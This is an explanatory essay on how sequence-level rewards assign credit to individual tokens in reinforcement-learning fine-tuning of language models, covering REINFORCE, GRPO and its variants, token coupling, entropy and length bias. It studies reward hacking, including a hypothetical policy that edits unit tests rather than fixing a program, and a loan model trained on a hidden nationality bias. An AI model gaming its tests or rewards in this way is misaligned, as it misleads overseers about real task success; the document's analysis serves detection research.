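# Which tokens a sequence-level reward credits, and what that reveals about unintended incentives

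## How one score for a whole response trains each token

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scorer rates the result, and a training algorithm makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to large language models that have already learned to predict text, to make them better at mathematics, programming or following instructions. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The score, however, usually arrives once, for the finished text, while the training step changes the probability of every token in it. The *credit assignment problem* is working out how much of the score to credit to each token. It affects both how fast a model learns and what it learns, since a score can reward things that its designers never meant to reward.

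A single mark, right or wrong, may have to train thousands of tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 writes an average of about 23,000 tokens per problem on a 2025 mathematics competition.

The language model is called the *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ are its adjustable parameters. It gives each possible next token a probability that depends on the *prefix*, meaning the prompt $x$ and all tokens written so far. A *response* $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is one complete sampled output, which many papers call a rollout. The *sequence-level reward* $R(x,y)$ is a single number for the whole response.

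### Where the score comes from

Some scorers, called *verifiers*, are programs that apply a rule, such as a unit test for code or an answer check for mathematics. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), for example, the rule gives 1 to a response that contains the correct final answer and 0 to any other. Where no rule works, developers train a second network, called a *reward model*. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) describe the usual method in *Back to Basics*. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the network learns to give the preferred one the higher score. Developers can use both kinds of scorer to train one model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning with rules alone and added preference rewards for helpfulness and safety in a later stage.

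A reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it learned from, and a policy in training drifts away from such text. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for distance from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before training. With $r(x,y)$ for the scorer's own number, the reward becomes

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

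The logarithm, averaged over the policy's responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this *KL penalty*. Ahmadian and colleagues consider the penalty crucial because without it the model's text loses coherence. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* drops it when a verifier gives the reward, on the grounds that a rule does not become less accurate as the policy changes. This is sound if the rule captures the task. But a test suite that a program can trick is flawed from the start, and without the penalty nothing in the objective slows the policy's drift towards exploiting that flaw.

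### From one score to every token

Training aims to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$. Take the scorer's number as fixed and leave the KL penalty aside. Only the probabilities then depend on $\theta$, and since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient (the direction in which the expected reward climbs fastest) is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

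This is the REINFORCE gradient, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. An algorithm can estimate it by sampling responses, scoring them and averaging. Now, the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given its prefix, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

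The same number $R(x,y)$ multiplies every term. A greeting at the start and the decisive digit at the end receive equal weight.

Training can treat the whole response as one action or each token as an action. If the reward comes only at the end, the expected gradient is the same either way. Ahmadian and colleagues found that the cruder whole-response approach works well in practice. Their REINFORCE variants beat PPO, an algorithm that trains an extra network to estimate the value of each partial response, by 3.2 to 20.3 percent in win rate. So a developer who only wants a higher score may have little reason to ask which tokens contributed to it.

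Suppose a policy opens its response with "Certainly" with probability 0.2 and then answers correctly with probability 0.5, whatever the opening. The designers intend to give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, but a flaw in the reward also adds 0.5 for the word "Certainly". The mean reward is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.6$.

| Response | Probability | Reward | Reward minus mean | Divided by standard deviation |
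|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly", right answer | 0.1 | 1.5 | +0.9 | +1.67 |
| "Certainly", wrong answer | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.19 |
| Other opening, right answer | 0.4 | 1.0 | +0.4 | +0.74 |
| Other opening, wrong answer | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.6 | −1.11 |

With the raw rewards, no response ever gets a negative weight. Sampled tokens go up or stay put, and the policy improves only because good ones go up more, which makes for a noisy estimate. The remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b$, a guess at the reward that does not depend on the token in question. What remains is the *advantage*: how much better the result is than expected. Subtracting $b$ costs nothing on average, because at any prefix

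$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_{y_t} \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the average direction of training, because probabilities sum to 1 however the parameters change. It does change the weight on each individual token, and can reverse its sign. In a response with "Certainly" and a wrong answer, for example, every token has weight +0.5 without a baseline and −0.1 with a baseline of 0.6.

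### GRPO and its two divisions

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method that much reasoning training now uses, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. It samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt (64 in that paper), and gives response $i$ the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation within the group. Every token of the response receives this same $\hat{A}_i$, "regardless of its individual contribution to the final outcome", as *FIPO* (2026), a proposal for finer credit, puts it. The last column of the table above gives the values for a group of ten responses in exactly the stated proportions. GRPO needs no value network, and it applies the KL penalty as a separate term of the training objective instead of inside the reward. From PPO it keeps a clipping rule that stops any one token's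 probability from moving too far in a step.

Using the group mean as the baseline is harmless, even though the mean includes the response's own reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* shows that subtracting it is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to subtracting the mean reward of the other responses. The divisions do distort training. When seven of eight responses are right, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it gives the one wrong response an advantage of −2.65. In a group split four to four, right responses get +1 and wrong ones get −1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, describes the result as a difficulty bias, in which very easy and very hard prompts count for more than prompts of middling difficulty. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, GRPO in effect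 maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$, which weights a prompt by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

When nothing else separates the responses, GRPO trains a trivial unintended preference as hard as a large one, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all ten responses to a prompt are correct, the eight without "Certainly" get a reward of 1.0 and the two with it get 1.5. The standard deviation falls to 0.2, and the two responses with "Certainly" get an advantage of +2.0, more than any response in the table. If the bonus were 0.05 instead of 0.5, their advantage would still be +2.0, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

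The other division is by length. GRPO averages over the tokens of each response, so a token's weight is $\hat{A}_i/T_i$, and each token of a wrong response is penalised less when the response is longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested a version without either division, "Dr. GRPO", by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school competition problems. Under standard GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO kept this growth in check and made wrong responses much shorter. The paper also found the length division in all five open-source PPO implementations it examined. An unintended incentive can therefore come from the optimiser even when the reward is faultless, and inspecting the reward alone would miss it.

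### Four quantities under one name

Credit has no agreed mathematical definition. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) lists nine common measures of an action's influence without identifying one as correct. Zhang warns against collapsing them into "an unspecified scalar" called credit. For a language model trained with a sequence-level reward, it is useful to distinguish four measures.

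*Assigned credit* is the weight that the training algorithm puts on a token's log-probability. *DeepSeekMath* calls this weight the gradient coefficient and uses it to compare training methods. In plain fine-tuning on good examples, every token has a coefficient of 1, while in GRPO the coefficient varies with the reward and can be negative. *Value credit* is the change in expected reward from adding a token to its prefix. *Score attribution* is the part of a finished response's reward-model score that an analyst attributes to a token. *Measured update* is the change in a token's log-probability after a training step or run.

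In the example, these are the four values for the word "Certainly", with the mean reward as the baseline, no division by the standard deviation, and $\eta$ for the size of the training step:

| Credit of "Certainly" | Before a right answer | Before a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned credit | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| Value credit | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Score attribution | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Measured update | +0.064 $\eta$ | +0.064 $\eta$ |

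The value credit of "Certainly" is +0.4 because the token raises the expected reward from 0.6 to 1.0. The answer comes later and cannot change that credit. The assigned credit does depend on the answer, but its average over right and wrong answers is also $(0.9 - 0.1)/2 = 0.4$. The two match on average only at the opening token, because the baseline is the expected reward just before it. A right answer after "Certainly" has an assigned credit of +0.9 but a value credit of only +0.5, because the opening token had already raised the expected reward by the other 0.4.

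Score attribution compares the response with the same response minus the word. Value credit compares the word with the policy's average opening, and a fifth of those openings already earn the bonus. The difference is small here but grows during training, and value credit can't be used to detect a habit that the policy has fully learned. Once the policy opens every response with "Certainly", the expected reward is 1.0 both before and after the word, so its value credit is zero, while its score attribution is still +0.5.

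For the measured update, the table assumes that a single adjustable number sets the odds of "Certainly" and that the batch contains all four kinds of response in their true proportions. The word then becomes more likely, even though one of its two occurrences has negative assigned credit. Real networks share parameters between all tokens, so a token's assigned credit is an even weaker guide to how its probability changes. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) measured single GRPO updates and found that the proportions of tokens that became more likely and less likely were much the same in high-scoring and low-scoring responses.

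How much an update changes a word's probability also depends on how the text is split into tokens. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) considers a simplified update that adjusts only the sampled token's own raw score. The log-probability of a token with probability $p$ then changes by $\eta A(1-p)$, where $A$ is the advantage. If "Certainly" is one token with probability 0.2, its log-probability changes by $0.8\,\eta A$. If it is split into "Certain" with probability 0.4 and "ly" with probability 0.5, the word still has probability 0.2, but the same reward and advantage change its log-probability by $(0.6 + 0.5)\,\eta A = 1.1\,\eta A$.

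### Why no split of a reward is unique

Suppose an analyst ignores the algorithm and tries to divide the reward of 1.5 for "Certainly" plus a right answer between those two parts. There are two unknown shares but only one equation, which is that they add up to 1.5. A response of 23,000 tokens has 23,000 unknowns and still one equation, so many splits are possible. The analyst could assign the whole reward to the end, as the usual PPO set-up does when it places the scorer's number on the last token. An even split would give each part 0.75. A split based on how the designers' flaw arose would give 0.5 to "Certainly" and 1 to the right answer.

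One might hope that training would single out a correct division, since a wrong one would surely teach the wrong thing. A classical theorem disappoints that hope. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied extra rewards for intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping. Let $\Phi$ be any function that gives each state a number, its *potential*, and add to the reward of every step from state $s$ to state $s'$ the amount

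$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the task discounts later rewards. The best policy stays the same whatever $\Phi$ is. For a language model the state is the prefix and $\gamma$ is normally 1, so the proof takes one line: the added terms cancel in pairs along the response, leaving the potential at the end minus the potential of the prompt. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) spells out the conditions for rewards that come at the end, among them that the final potential be zero. Every response to a prompt then gains or loses the same constant, and no response overtakes another.

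The potentials can be arbitrary. If the prefix that ends in "Certainly" has a potential of −10 and all others have zero, the word receives −10 and the right answer after it receives 11.5. The best policy still uses "Certainly" every time, although a reader of those numbers would conclude that the reward punishes it. If the potential of each unfinished prefix is instead its expected reward, the shares become +0.4 and +0.5, which are the value credits. Value credit has a clear meaning, but it is only one of infinitely many ways to split the reward, and the reward does not determine which one to use.

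The difference in expected return between two actions in the same state is the same under every choice of potential. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, notes that shaping lowers the expected return of each action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, under any policy. In the example, opening with "Certainly" leads to an expected reward of 1.0 and any other opening to 0.5, and the difference is 0.5 under all potentials. Comparisons between alternative tokens at one prefix are therefore firmer evidence about a reward than a coloured map of credit along a single response.

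Inferring rewards from behaviour involves the same ambiguity. *From r to Q* (2024), a study of preference training, shows that adding the same amount to all of a language model's raw next-token scores changes the rewards inferred from those scores but not the policy. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that several reward functions can fit the same demonstrations or comparisons equally well, even with unlimited data.

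Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, potential differences are the only additions that are safe in every environment. Klassen describes a simulated cyclist that Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained with a bonus for riding towards the goal and no deduction for riding away from it. The cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point and collected the bonus on each lap. With a potential, the cyclist would have lost as much reward riding back as it gained riding out.

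In 1961 Marvin Minsky observed that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions", which makes it hard to know which decisions to credit. This became a practical problem in games and robotics, where rewards are often delayed. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proved that for a common family of learning methods, which pass value estimates back one step at a time, the number of updates needed to correct errors grows exponentially with the delay. *RUDDER* instead trains a network to predict the final return from the sequence of states and actions, and gives each step a reward equal to the amount by which it changed the prediction. The total reward for the episode stays the same, so the best policies do too. Ideally, each step receives the difference between its expected return and that of the step before, which leaves no reward still to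 come on average. Applied to "Certainly" and a right answer, this gives 1.0 to the first and 0.5 to the second. The 1.0 includes the 0.6 that the policy would have expected anyway, because the first token has no earlier step whose expected return could be subtracted.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues also found that if the last state of a sequence records everything that happened earlier, the network can predict the return from that state alone, and the actions that earned the reward get no credit. Language models share this problem because a prefix contains every earlier token. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes another method, IRCR, which spreads the return evenly over all steps, much as GRPO gives all tokens one advantage.

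### Incentives that nobody intended

An *unintended incentive* is a feature that raises the reward although the designers did not mean to reward it, such as the word "Certainly" above. It is a property of the training set-up and exists before the first update. *Reward hacking* is behavior in which a policy gets a high reward through a flaw in the reward without doing the intended task. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a proxy reward, the one actually used in training, unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. The reward in the example is hackable, because a policy that always opens with "Certainly" and is right only 30 percent of the time gets 0.8 on average, more than the original 0.6, with fewer right answers.

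Almost every imperfect reward is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. Their definition shows that a worse policy could score higher on the proxy, not that training will produce one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore counts reward hacking only when a policy optimised for the proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the policy it started from. By that standard, a model that learns to say "Certainly" every time and stays right half the time has not hacked its reward, since its answers are no worse.

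On a chart of the mean reward, that outcome would look like success, with a rise from 0.6 to 1.0 but no additional right answers. The KL penalty would hardly interfere. At $\beta = 0.04$, the strength used in *DeepSeekMath*, raising the probability of the word from 0.2 to 0.8 adds a penalty of $0.04 \times \ln 4$, or about 0.055, each time the word appears, against a bonus of 0.5. In this toy case, the flaw is visible in the definition of the reward. A reward model with billions of parameters, or a test suite with an undiscovered hole, has no explicit line that adds 0.5 for "Certainly". The question is whether examining the credit on individual tokens, before training or in its first steps, can reveal such a hidden bonus while the policy still opens with the rewarded word only one time in five.

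## What happens to individual tokens when all get the same credit

In a small group of responses, GRPO can make a word less likely even though the reward favours it. Suppose that it samples these four responses from the policy in the "Certainly" example:

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "Certainly", wrong answer | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| Other opening, right answer | 1.0 | +0.90 |
| Other opening, wrong answer | 0.0 | −1.51 |
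| Other opening, right answer | 1.0 | +0.90 |

The only response with "Certainly" scored below the group mean of 0.625, so GRPO lowers the word's probability, even though the word raises the expected reward. Here it happened to precede a wrong answer, which reduced the score by more than the bonus for "Certainly" increased it.

Only averaging over many groups recovers the bonus. If a single number sets the odds of "Certainly", the word becomes more likely whenever the responses that contain it score higher, on average, than the rest of their group. With four responses per group, this policy has a 43 percent chance of producing a group that makes the word more likely and a 12 percent chance of producing one that makes it less likely. The other 45 percent of groups don't change the word's odds, mostly because none of the four responses contains it. With 64 responses per group, as in *DeepSeekMath*,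 fewer than one group in a hundred makes the word less likely.

### How tokens move each other

*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* works out how tokens that share a network's parameters move each other in a single update. Number the tokens in a batch from 1 to $N$. Let $A_k$ be the advantage that token $k$ takes from its response, and let $g_k$ be the gradient of its log-probability. A plain gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the parameters by

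$$\theta' - \theta = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} A_k\, g_k .$$

For a small step, the log-probability of token $j$ changes by the inner product of this step with $g_j$:

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j\,\lVert g_j\rVert^2 + \sum_{k\neq j} A_k\,\langle g_j, g_k\rangle\Big).$$

The first term is the token's own contribution, which always has the sign of the advantage because a squared length can't be negative. The sum is the *coupling* with all other tokens in the batch. The inner product $\langle g_j, g_k\rangle$, called the *coupling kernel*, is positive if making token $k$ more likely also makes token $j$ more likely.

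Coupling explains why "Certainly" became more likely in the earlier example even when a wrong answer followed and its advantage was −0.1. Suppose there are ten responses in their true proportions, and only the opening tokens count. The "Certainly" before a wrong answer contributes −0.064, the one before a right answer contributes +0.576, and the eight other openings together contribute +0.128. The total is 0.64, and dividing by ten gives the measured update of +0.064 $\eta$.

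Most pairs of tokens hardly affect each other. To see which ones do, the paper considers only the last layer of the network. This layer multiplies the hidden state $h$, a vector that encodes the prefix, by a matrix to get a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The kernel then splits into two factors:

$$\langle g_j, g_k\rangle \approx \langle h_j, h_k\rangle\,\langle r_j, r_k\rangle, \qquad r_j = e_j - \pi_j .$$

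Here $e_j$ has a 1 for the sampled token and 0 for every other, and $\pi_j$ lists the policy's probabilities at that position. The first factor measures how similar the two contexts are to the network, and in the paper's measurements it was generally positive. The second factor therefore does most of the selecting. If both positions hold the same token $o$, it is roughly

$$(1-\pi_j(o))\,(1-\pi_k(o)).$$

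This factor is 0.64 for two occurrences of the same token that each had a probability of 0.2, and 0.0001 for two that each had a probability of 0.99. If the tokens differ, the factor depends on how likely each was in the other's place and how much the two sets of probabilities overlap, and it is usually very small. Alternative tokens at the same position are an exception, since one can gain probability only if others lose it. Strong coupling therefore occurs mainly between identical tokens whose probabilities were well below 1.

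A batch normally contains responses to many prompts. An uncertain opening that recurs across them can receive updates from every prompt's group, while a step specific to one problem receives updates only from that problem's group. If the formula is right, a favorite word that suits almost any prompt is well placed to accumulate credit.

The paper tested the coupling rule by running each update twice, once normally and once with a chosen set of tokens left out of the training objective, to see whether including the set raised the probability of a given token. Randomly chosen sets raised it in 50 percent of cases, which is chance level. Sets of other occurrences of the same token, also predicted with low confidence, raised it in 75 percent. Sets that met only one of these two conditions raised it in 66 and 43 percent. The rule is therefore a strong tendency, with exceptions in a quarter of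 cases.

These tests used plain gradient descent, whereas language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size. At the first step, Adam keeps little more than the sign of each gradient, which would have hidden how much each token contributed. The last-layer simplification is also approximate, since updating only that layer moved tokens in the same direction as a full update about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent by chance.

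### Half the tokens move against their advantage

The paper measured single GRPO updates in three Qwen models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters training on mathematics problems. Nearly half of the tokens moved against the sign of their advantage, which the paper calls *token flipping*. The changes were about as large in right responses as in wrong ones. Most of the flipping disappeared when only the right responses contributed to the update, so it comes from right and wrong responses acting on each other. The count includes very small movements, because the threshold was one millionth.

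This leaves the puzzle of how training works at all if half the tokens go the "wrong" way. The paper's answer, the *cancellation hypothesis*, is that tokens common to right and wrong responses receive opposite pushes that largely cancel, while tokens more typical of right responses keep a net push upwards. For any feature $u$, such as a word, let $m_{i,u}$ be how strongly response $i$ contains it, and let $\bar m_u$ be the group average. The net push along $u$ is

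$$S_u = \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, m_{i,u} = \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,(m_{i,u} - \bar m_u).$$

The second form is valid because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Dividing it by $G$ gives the covariance between the advantage and the presence of the feature, which also appears in attempts to predict whole training runs. This covariance is zero for a feature that is equally common in high-scoring and low-scoring responses.

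This formula applies whether or not the designers meant to reward the feature. Without the division by the standard deviation, the covariance for "Certainly" is the bonus times $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the word's probability. At $p = 0.2$ this gives $0.5 \times 0.16 = 0.08$, so the filter that removes ordinary formatting from the update keeps this word. At $p = 0.01$ the covariance is 0.005. A rare exploit with the same bonus therefore starts with a push about one sixteenth as large and is correspondingly harder to see in the first batches.

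"Presence" is a loose term for tokens later in a response, because $m_{i,u}$ comes from the gradient of the log-probability, which compares the sampled token with the policy's predictions after that prefix. Suppose a good opening step leads to both a stock phrase and a right answer. Right responses will contain the phrase more often, but if the policy almost always writes it after that step, its gradient is close to zero. Averaged over enough samples, and ignoring GRPO's two divisions, a token gains only if choosing it raises the expected reward. Choosing "Certainly" does raise it because of the bonus, so more data would strengthen the unintended lesson.

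The paper offers two kinds of evidence that cancellation produces useful credit. The first is a comparison of two updates from the same saved model and batch, one using only the right responses and the other using right and wrong responses, as normal. The update from right responses alone mostly boosted symbols, determiners and other template tokens. The normal update shifted the gains towards nouns, verbs and the conjunctions that link steps of an argument. However, the paper sorted tokens with an automatic part-of-speech tagger, and a conjunction is weak evidence of reasoning.

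The paper also estimated the value of a sample of boosted and suppressed tokens, meaning how much each one changed the chance of a right answer. It did this by generating 256 continuations from just after the token and 256 from just before it. Boosted tokens had the higher average value, whether they came from right or wrong responses. The gap widened with larger batches and more responses per prompt, but it was small enough that the paper plots it in thousandths. When about half the continuations are right, each token's estimate has a standard error of about 0.04, so the method can show a gap between large sets of tokens but can't show whether a particular token deserved its boost. The gap shrank and sometimes reversed where almost all responses were wrong or almost all were right. That makes a rare exploit harder to spot early, because an exploit that succeeds once in a hundred attempts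 produces groups where almost all responses fail.

If cancellation matters, splitting the responses to one prompt across updates should hurt performance. Training software often does this by dividing a batch at random into smaller pieces and updating the policy after each one, so opposite pushes arrive at different steps and the later ones act on a changed policy. In the paper's experiments, all responses to a prompt stayed together, and each update balanced right and wrong responses. Average scores on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.8 to 45.0 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model, from 31.9 to 36.1 for the 1.7-billion one and from 49.1 to 50.8 for the 4-billion one. The largest gain is partly due to the baseline collapsing during training. Balancing also discards some responses, which changes the training data as well as how the pushes cancel. Still, putting right and wrong responses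 into separate updates made performance worse, as the cancellation hypothesis predicts.

All these experiments used mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward. Anything that correlates with the reward therefore also correlates with a correct answer, so the results can't distinguish credit for good reasoning from credit for whatever the scorer rewards. A test that deliberately added a bonus for a feature unrelated to correctness would distinguish the two.

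### Updates concentrate where the policy is unsure

Tokens with the same advantage can get very different updates. The push on a sampled token is proportional to $1-p$, as in the example of the split word, so a token with probability 0.2 gets 80 times the push of one with probability 0.99. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) shows that the average of this factor over the tokens the policy might sample at a position is $1 - \sum_v \pi(v)^2$. The average is 0.32 when the two possible tokens have probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.02 when they have probabilities 0.01 and 0.99.

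The usual measure of such uncertainty is *entropy*, $-\sum_v \pi(v)\log \pi(v)$, which is zero when the next token is certain and grows as the policy spreads its probability over more options. *GMTS* (2026), which selects tokens for training by the size of their gradients, finds that this size rises roughly linearly with entropy on logarithmic axes. Low-probability tokens also tend to produce larger gradients. According to *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), tokens with a probability below 0.2 together produce a gradient 4.09 times as long as the full gradient, while those above 0.8 produce one half as long. The gradient from a subset of tokens can be longer than the full gradient because gradients that point in different directions partly cancel when added.

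The imbalance is still there at the end of training. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The original model generated 64 tokens for each of 32 problems, always choosing the most likely token, and Verma computed each token's log-probability under both versions. The rank correlation between a token's entropy and the size of its log-probability change was 0.95. The highest-entropy half of the tokens accounted for 99.8 percent of the total change, the top tenth for 70.3 percent and the top twentieth for 49.9 percent.

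This pattern is partly arithmetic. Every token in the test was the original model's first choice, and a first choice with probability 0.999 can gain at most 0.001 in log-probability. The test was therefore bound to make confident tokens look stable, though the result is still informative because their log-probability could have fallen far more. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared the models' whole predictions instead of one token from each. Positions where the prediction barely changed mostly had low entropy, as expected, but positions where it changed a lot included both confident and uncertain ones. A search for unintended changes that covered only high-entropy positions would therefore miss some of the largest changes.

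Much of the useful learning does come from uncertain tokens. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy matched or beat training on all tokens across six benchmarks. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that leaving out low-probability tokens hurt performance. High-entropy and low-probability tokens overlap but aren't identical, because a policy can occasionally sample an unlikely token from a confident prediction. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* suggests that selecting by entropy works well because it favours informative tokens from flatter distributions, which are more stable under updates.

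With a hidden incentive, the largest update may therefore fall outside the text that earned the reward. For example, a policy solving a programming task might, at one uncertain token, start to edit the unit tests instead of the program. The rest of the edit may then be highly predictable. The reward depends on the edit, but the update falls mostly on the uncertain token, where the policy could still have done something else. An analyst would have to read on from that token to find the exploit.

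### Frequent tokens can drown out decisive ones

Cancellation between right and wrong responses is rarely exact, and for common tokens the remainder can be large. Zhang, Wu and Lin (2026), in *DelTA*, rewrite the first-order formula by grouping its terms by the sign of the advantage. For a candidate token with gradient $v$,

$$\Delta \log p \;\propto\; M_+\,\langle v, \bar\mu_+\rangle - M_-\,\langle v, \bar\mu_-\rangle .$$

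Here $\bar\mu_+$ is the advantage-weighted average gradient over all tokens in responses with positive advantage, and $M_+$ is the sum of the weights. For responses with negative advantage, the corresponding quantities are $\bar\mu_-$ and $M_-$. A token becomes more likely if its gradient aligns better with $\bar\mu_+$ than with $\bar\mu_-$, after weighting by $M_+$ and $M_-$. The update therefore acts as a linear classifier that separates the tokens it makes more likely from those it makes less likely.

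Zhang and colleagues argue that an average mostly reflects what is common. Formatting tokens and names from the problem are common in both good and bad responses, so they pull both averages towards themselves and away from the rarer tokens that separate good responses from bad. Suppose a group contains equal numbers of right and wrong responses. A formatting token appears 50 times in each right response and 48 times in each wrong one, while a decisive step appears once in each right response and never in a wrong one. If single occurrences had equal gradients, the formatting token would have twice the net effect of the decisive step, even though the difference between 50 and 48 might be pure chance.

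In practice, formatting tokens usually get smaller gradients because the policy predicts them with confidence, but they can still have a large combined effect if they are frequent. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) measured this effect in distillation, where a model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities without a reward. One class of frequent tokens had a median gradient of about 0.016 per occurrence, compared with 0.54 for rare tokens on which student and teacher disagreed strongly, yet the frequent tokens dominated the summed update.

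*DelTA* gives slightly more weight to tokens whose gradients lie closer to the average of their own side than to that of the other side. The weights range from 0.8 to 1.2. On seven mathematics benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 28.4 percent, compared with 25.1 percent for the best competing method and 23.0 percent for the unweighted baseline, a variant of GRPO called DAPO. Zhang and colleagues also tried using the weights only to select which tokens to train on. Training on the highest-weighted half beat training on all tokens, training on a random half did about as well as training on all of them, and training on the lowest-weighted half soon collapsed.

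In one control, the weights depended only on how close a token was to its own side, without comparing it to the other side. The average on four benchmarks was 17.9 percent, below the 19.1 percent of unweighted training and well below *DelTA*'s 23.3 percent. Boosting what is typical of successful responses is harmful if failed responses have it too. But *DelTA* separates responses by reward, so it depends on the scorer. If a flawed scorer rewarded "Certainly", that word would be one of the tokens that best separate the two sides, and with sharper credit the model would probably learn to use it faster.

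### How dividing by length creates an incentive

Standard GRPO divides by response length, so an advantage of −1 gives each token a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token response and −0.001 in a 1,000-token response. Suppose a policy has written 99 tokens of a solution that will fail whatever it does next. If it stops at token 100, the stopping token gets a weight of −0.01. If it continues to 1,000 tokens, token 100 gets only −0.001. Stopping is penalized ten times as much as continuing, even though both failures score zero. When the answer is right, the signs reverse and stopping gets ten times the credit. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* explains that the policy therefore learns to write shorter correct responses and longer incorrect ones.

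The net effect on length should then depend on how often the policy succeeds. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that high accuracy leads to shorter responses and low accuracy to longer ones. It describes the bias as modest in GRPO, where right and wrong responses contribute roughly equally to a step, and stronger in GSPO, a variant that compares the old and new policies' probabilities for whole responses instead of single tokens. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), however, found that under GRPO's averaging, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote much longer wrong answers than right ones.

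That difference alone does not prove the cause, since harder problems tend to produce both longer attempts and more errors. The comparison with Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* is better evidence because it changed the algorithm and kept the task the same. But Dr. GRPO also removed the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

Averaging over all tokens in a group, as DAPO does, removes the smaller per-token penalty for long failures, but length still affects the update. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) shows that responses with positive and negative advantages then count in proportion to their average lengths. If wrong responses are twice as long as right ones, they get twice the weight. The paper calls this a bias, though the original policy gradient also sums over tokens without dividing by each response's length. It is a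 flaw if the goal is to give successes and failures equal influence, but not if the goal is to follow the gradient of expected reward. In either case, when responses grow longer, it makes sense to check the averaging rule before concluding that the scorer rewards length.

### Text that merely accompanied success

A reward computed only from the final answer also trains the reasoning written before it, a side effect that *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* examines. Some of this text may be *vestigial reasoning*, which training reinforced because it accompanied success, even though it does not help the model reach its answer.

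A policy might be trained to decide loan applications with a reward that secretly favours Canadian applicants. If it mentions a Canadian applicant's steady job and then approves the loan, the remark gets the same positive advantage as the decision. Over many samples, this accidental credit should mostly cancel out, but training uses finite batches, and the reward doesn't consistently discourage a harmless remark. The remark can become more common by chance until it appears in nearly every response, leaving hardly any without it for comparison.

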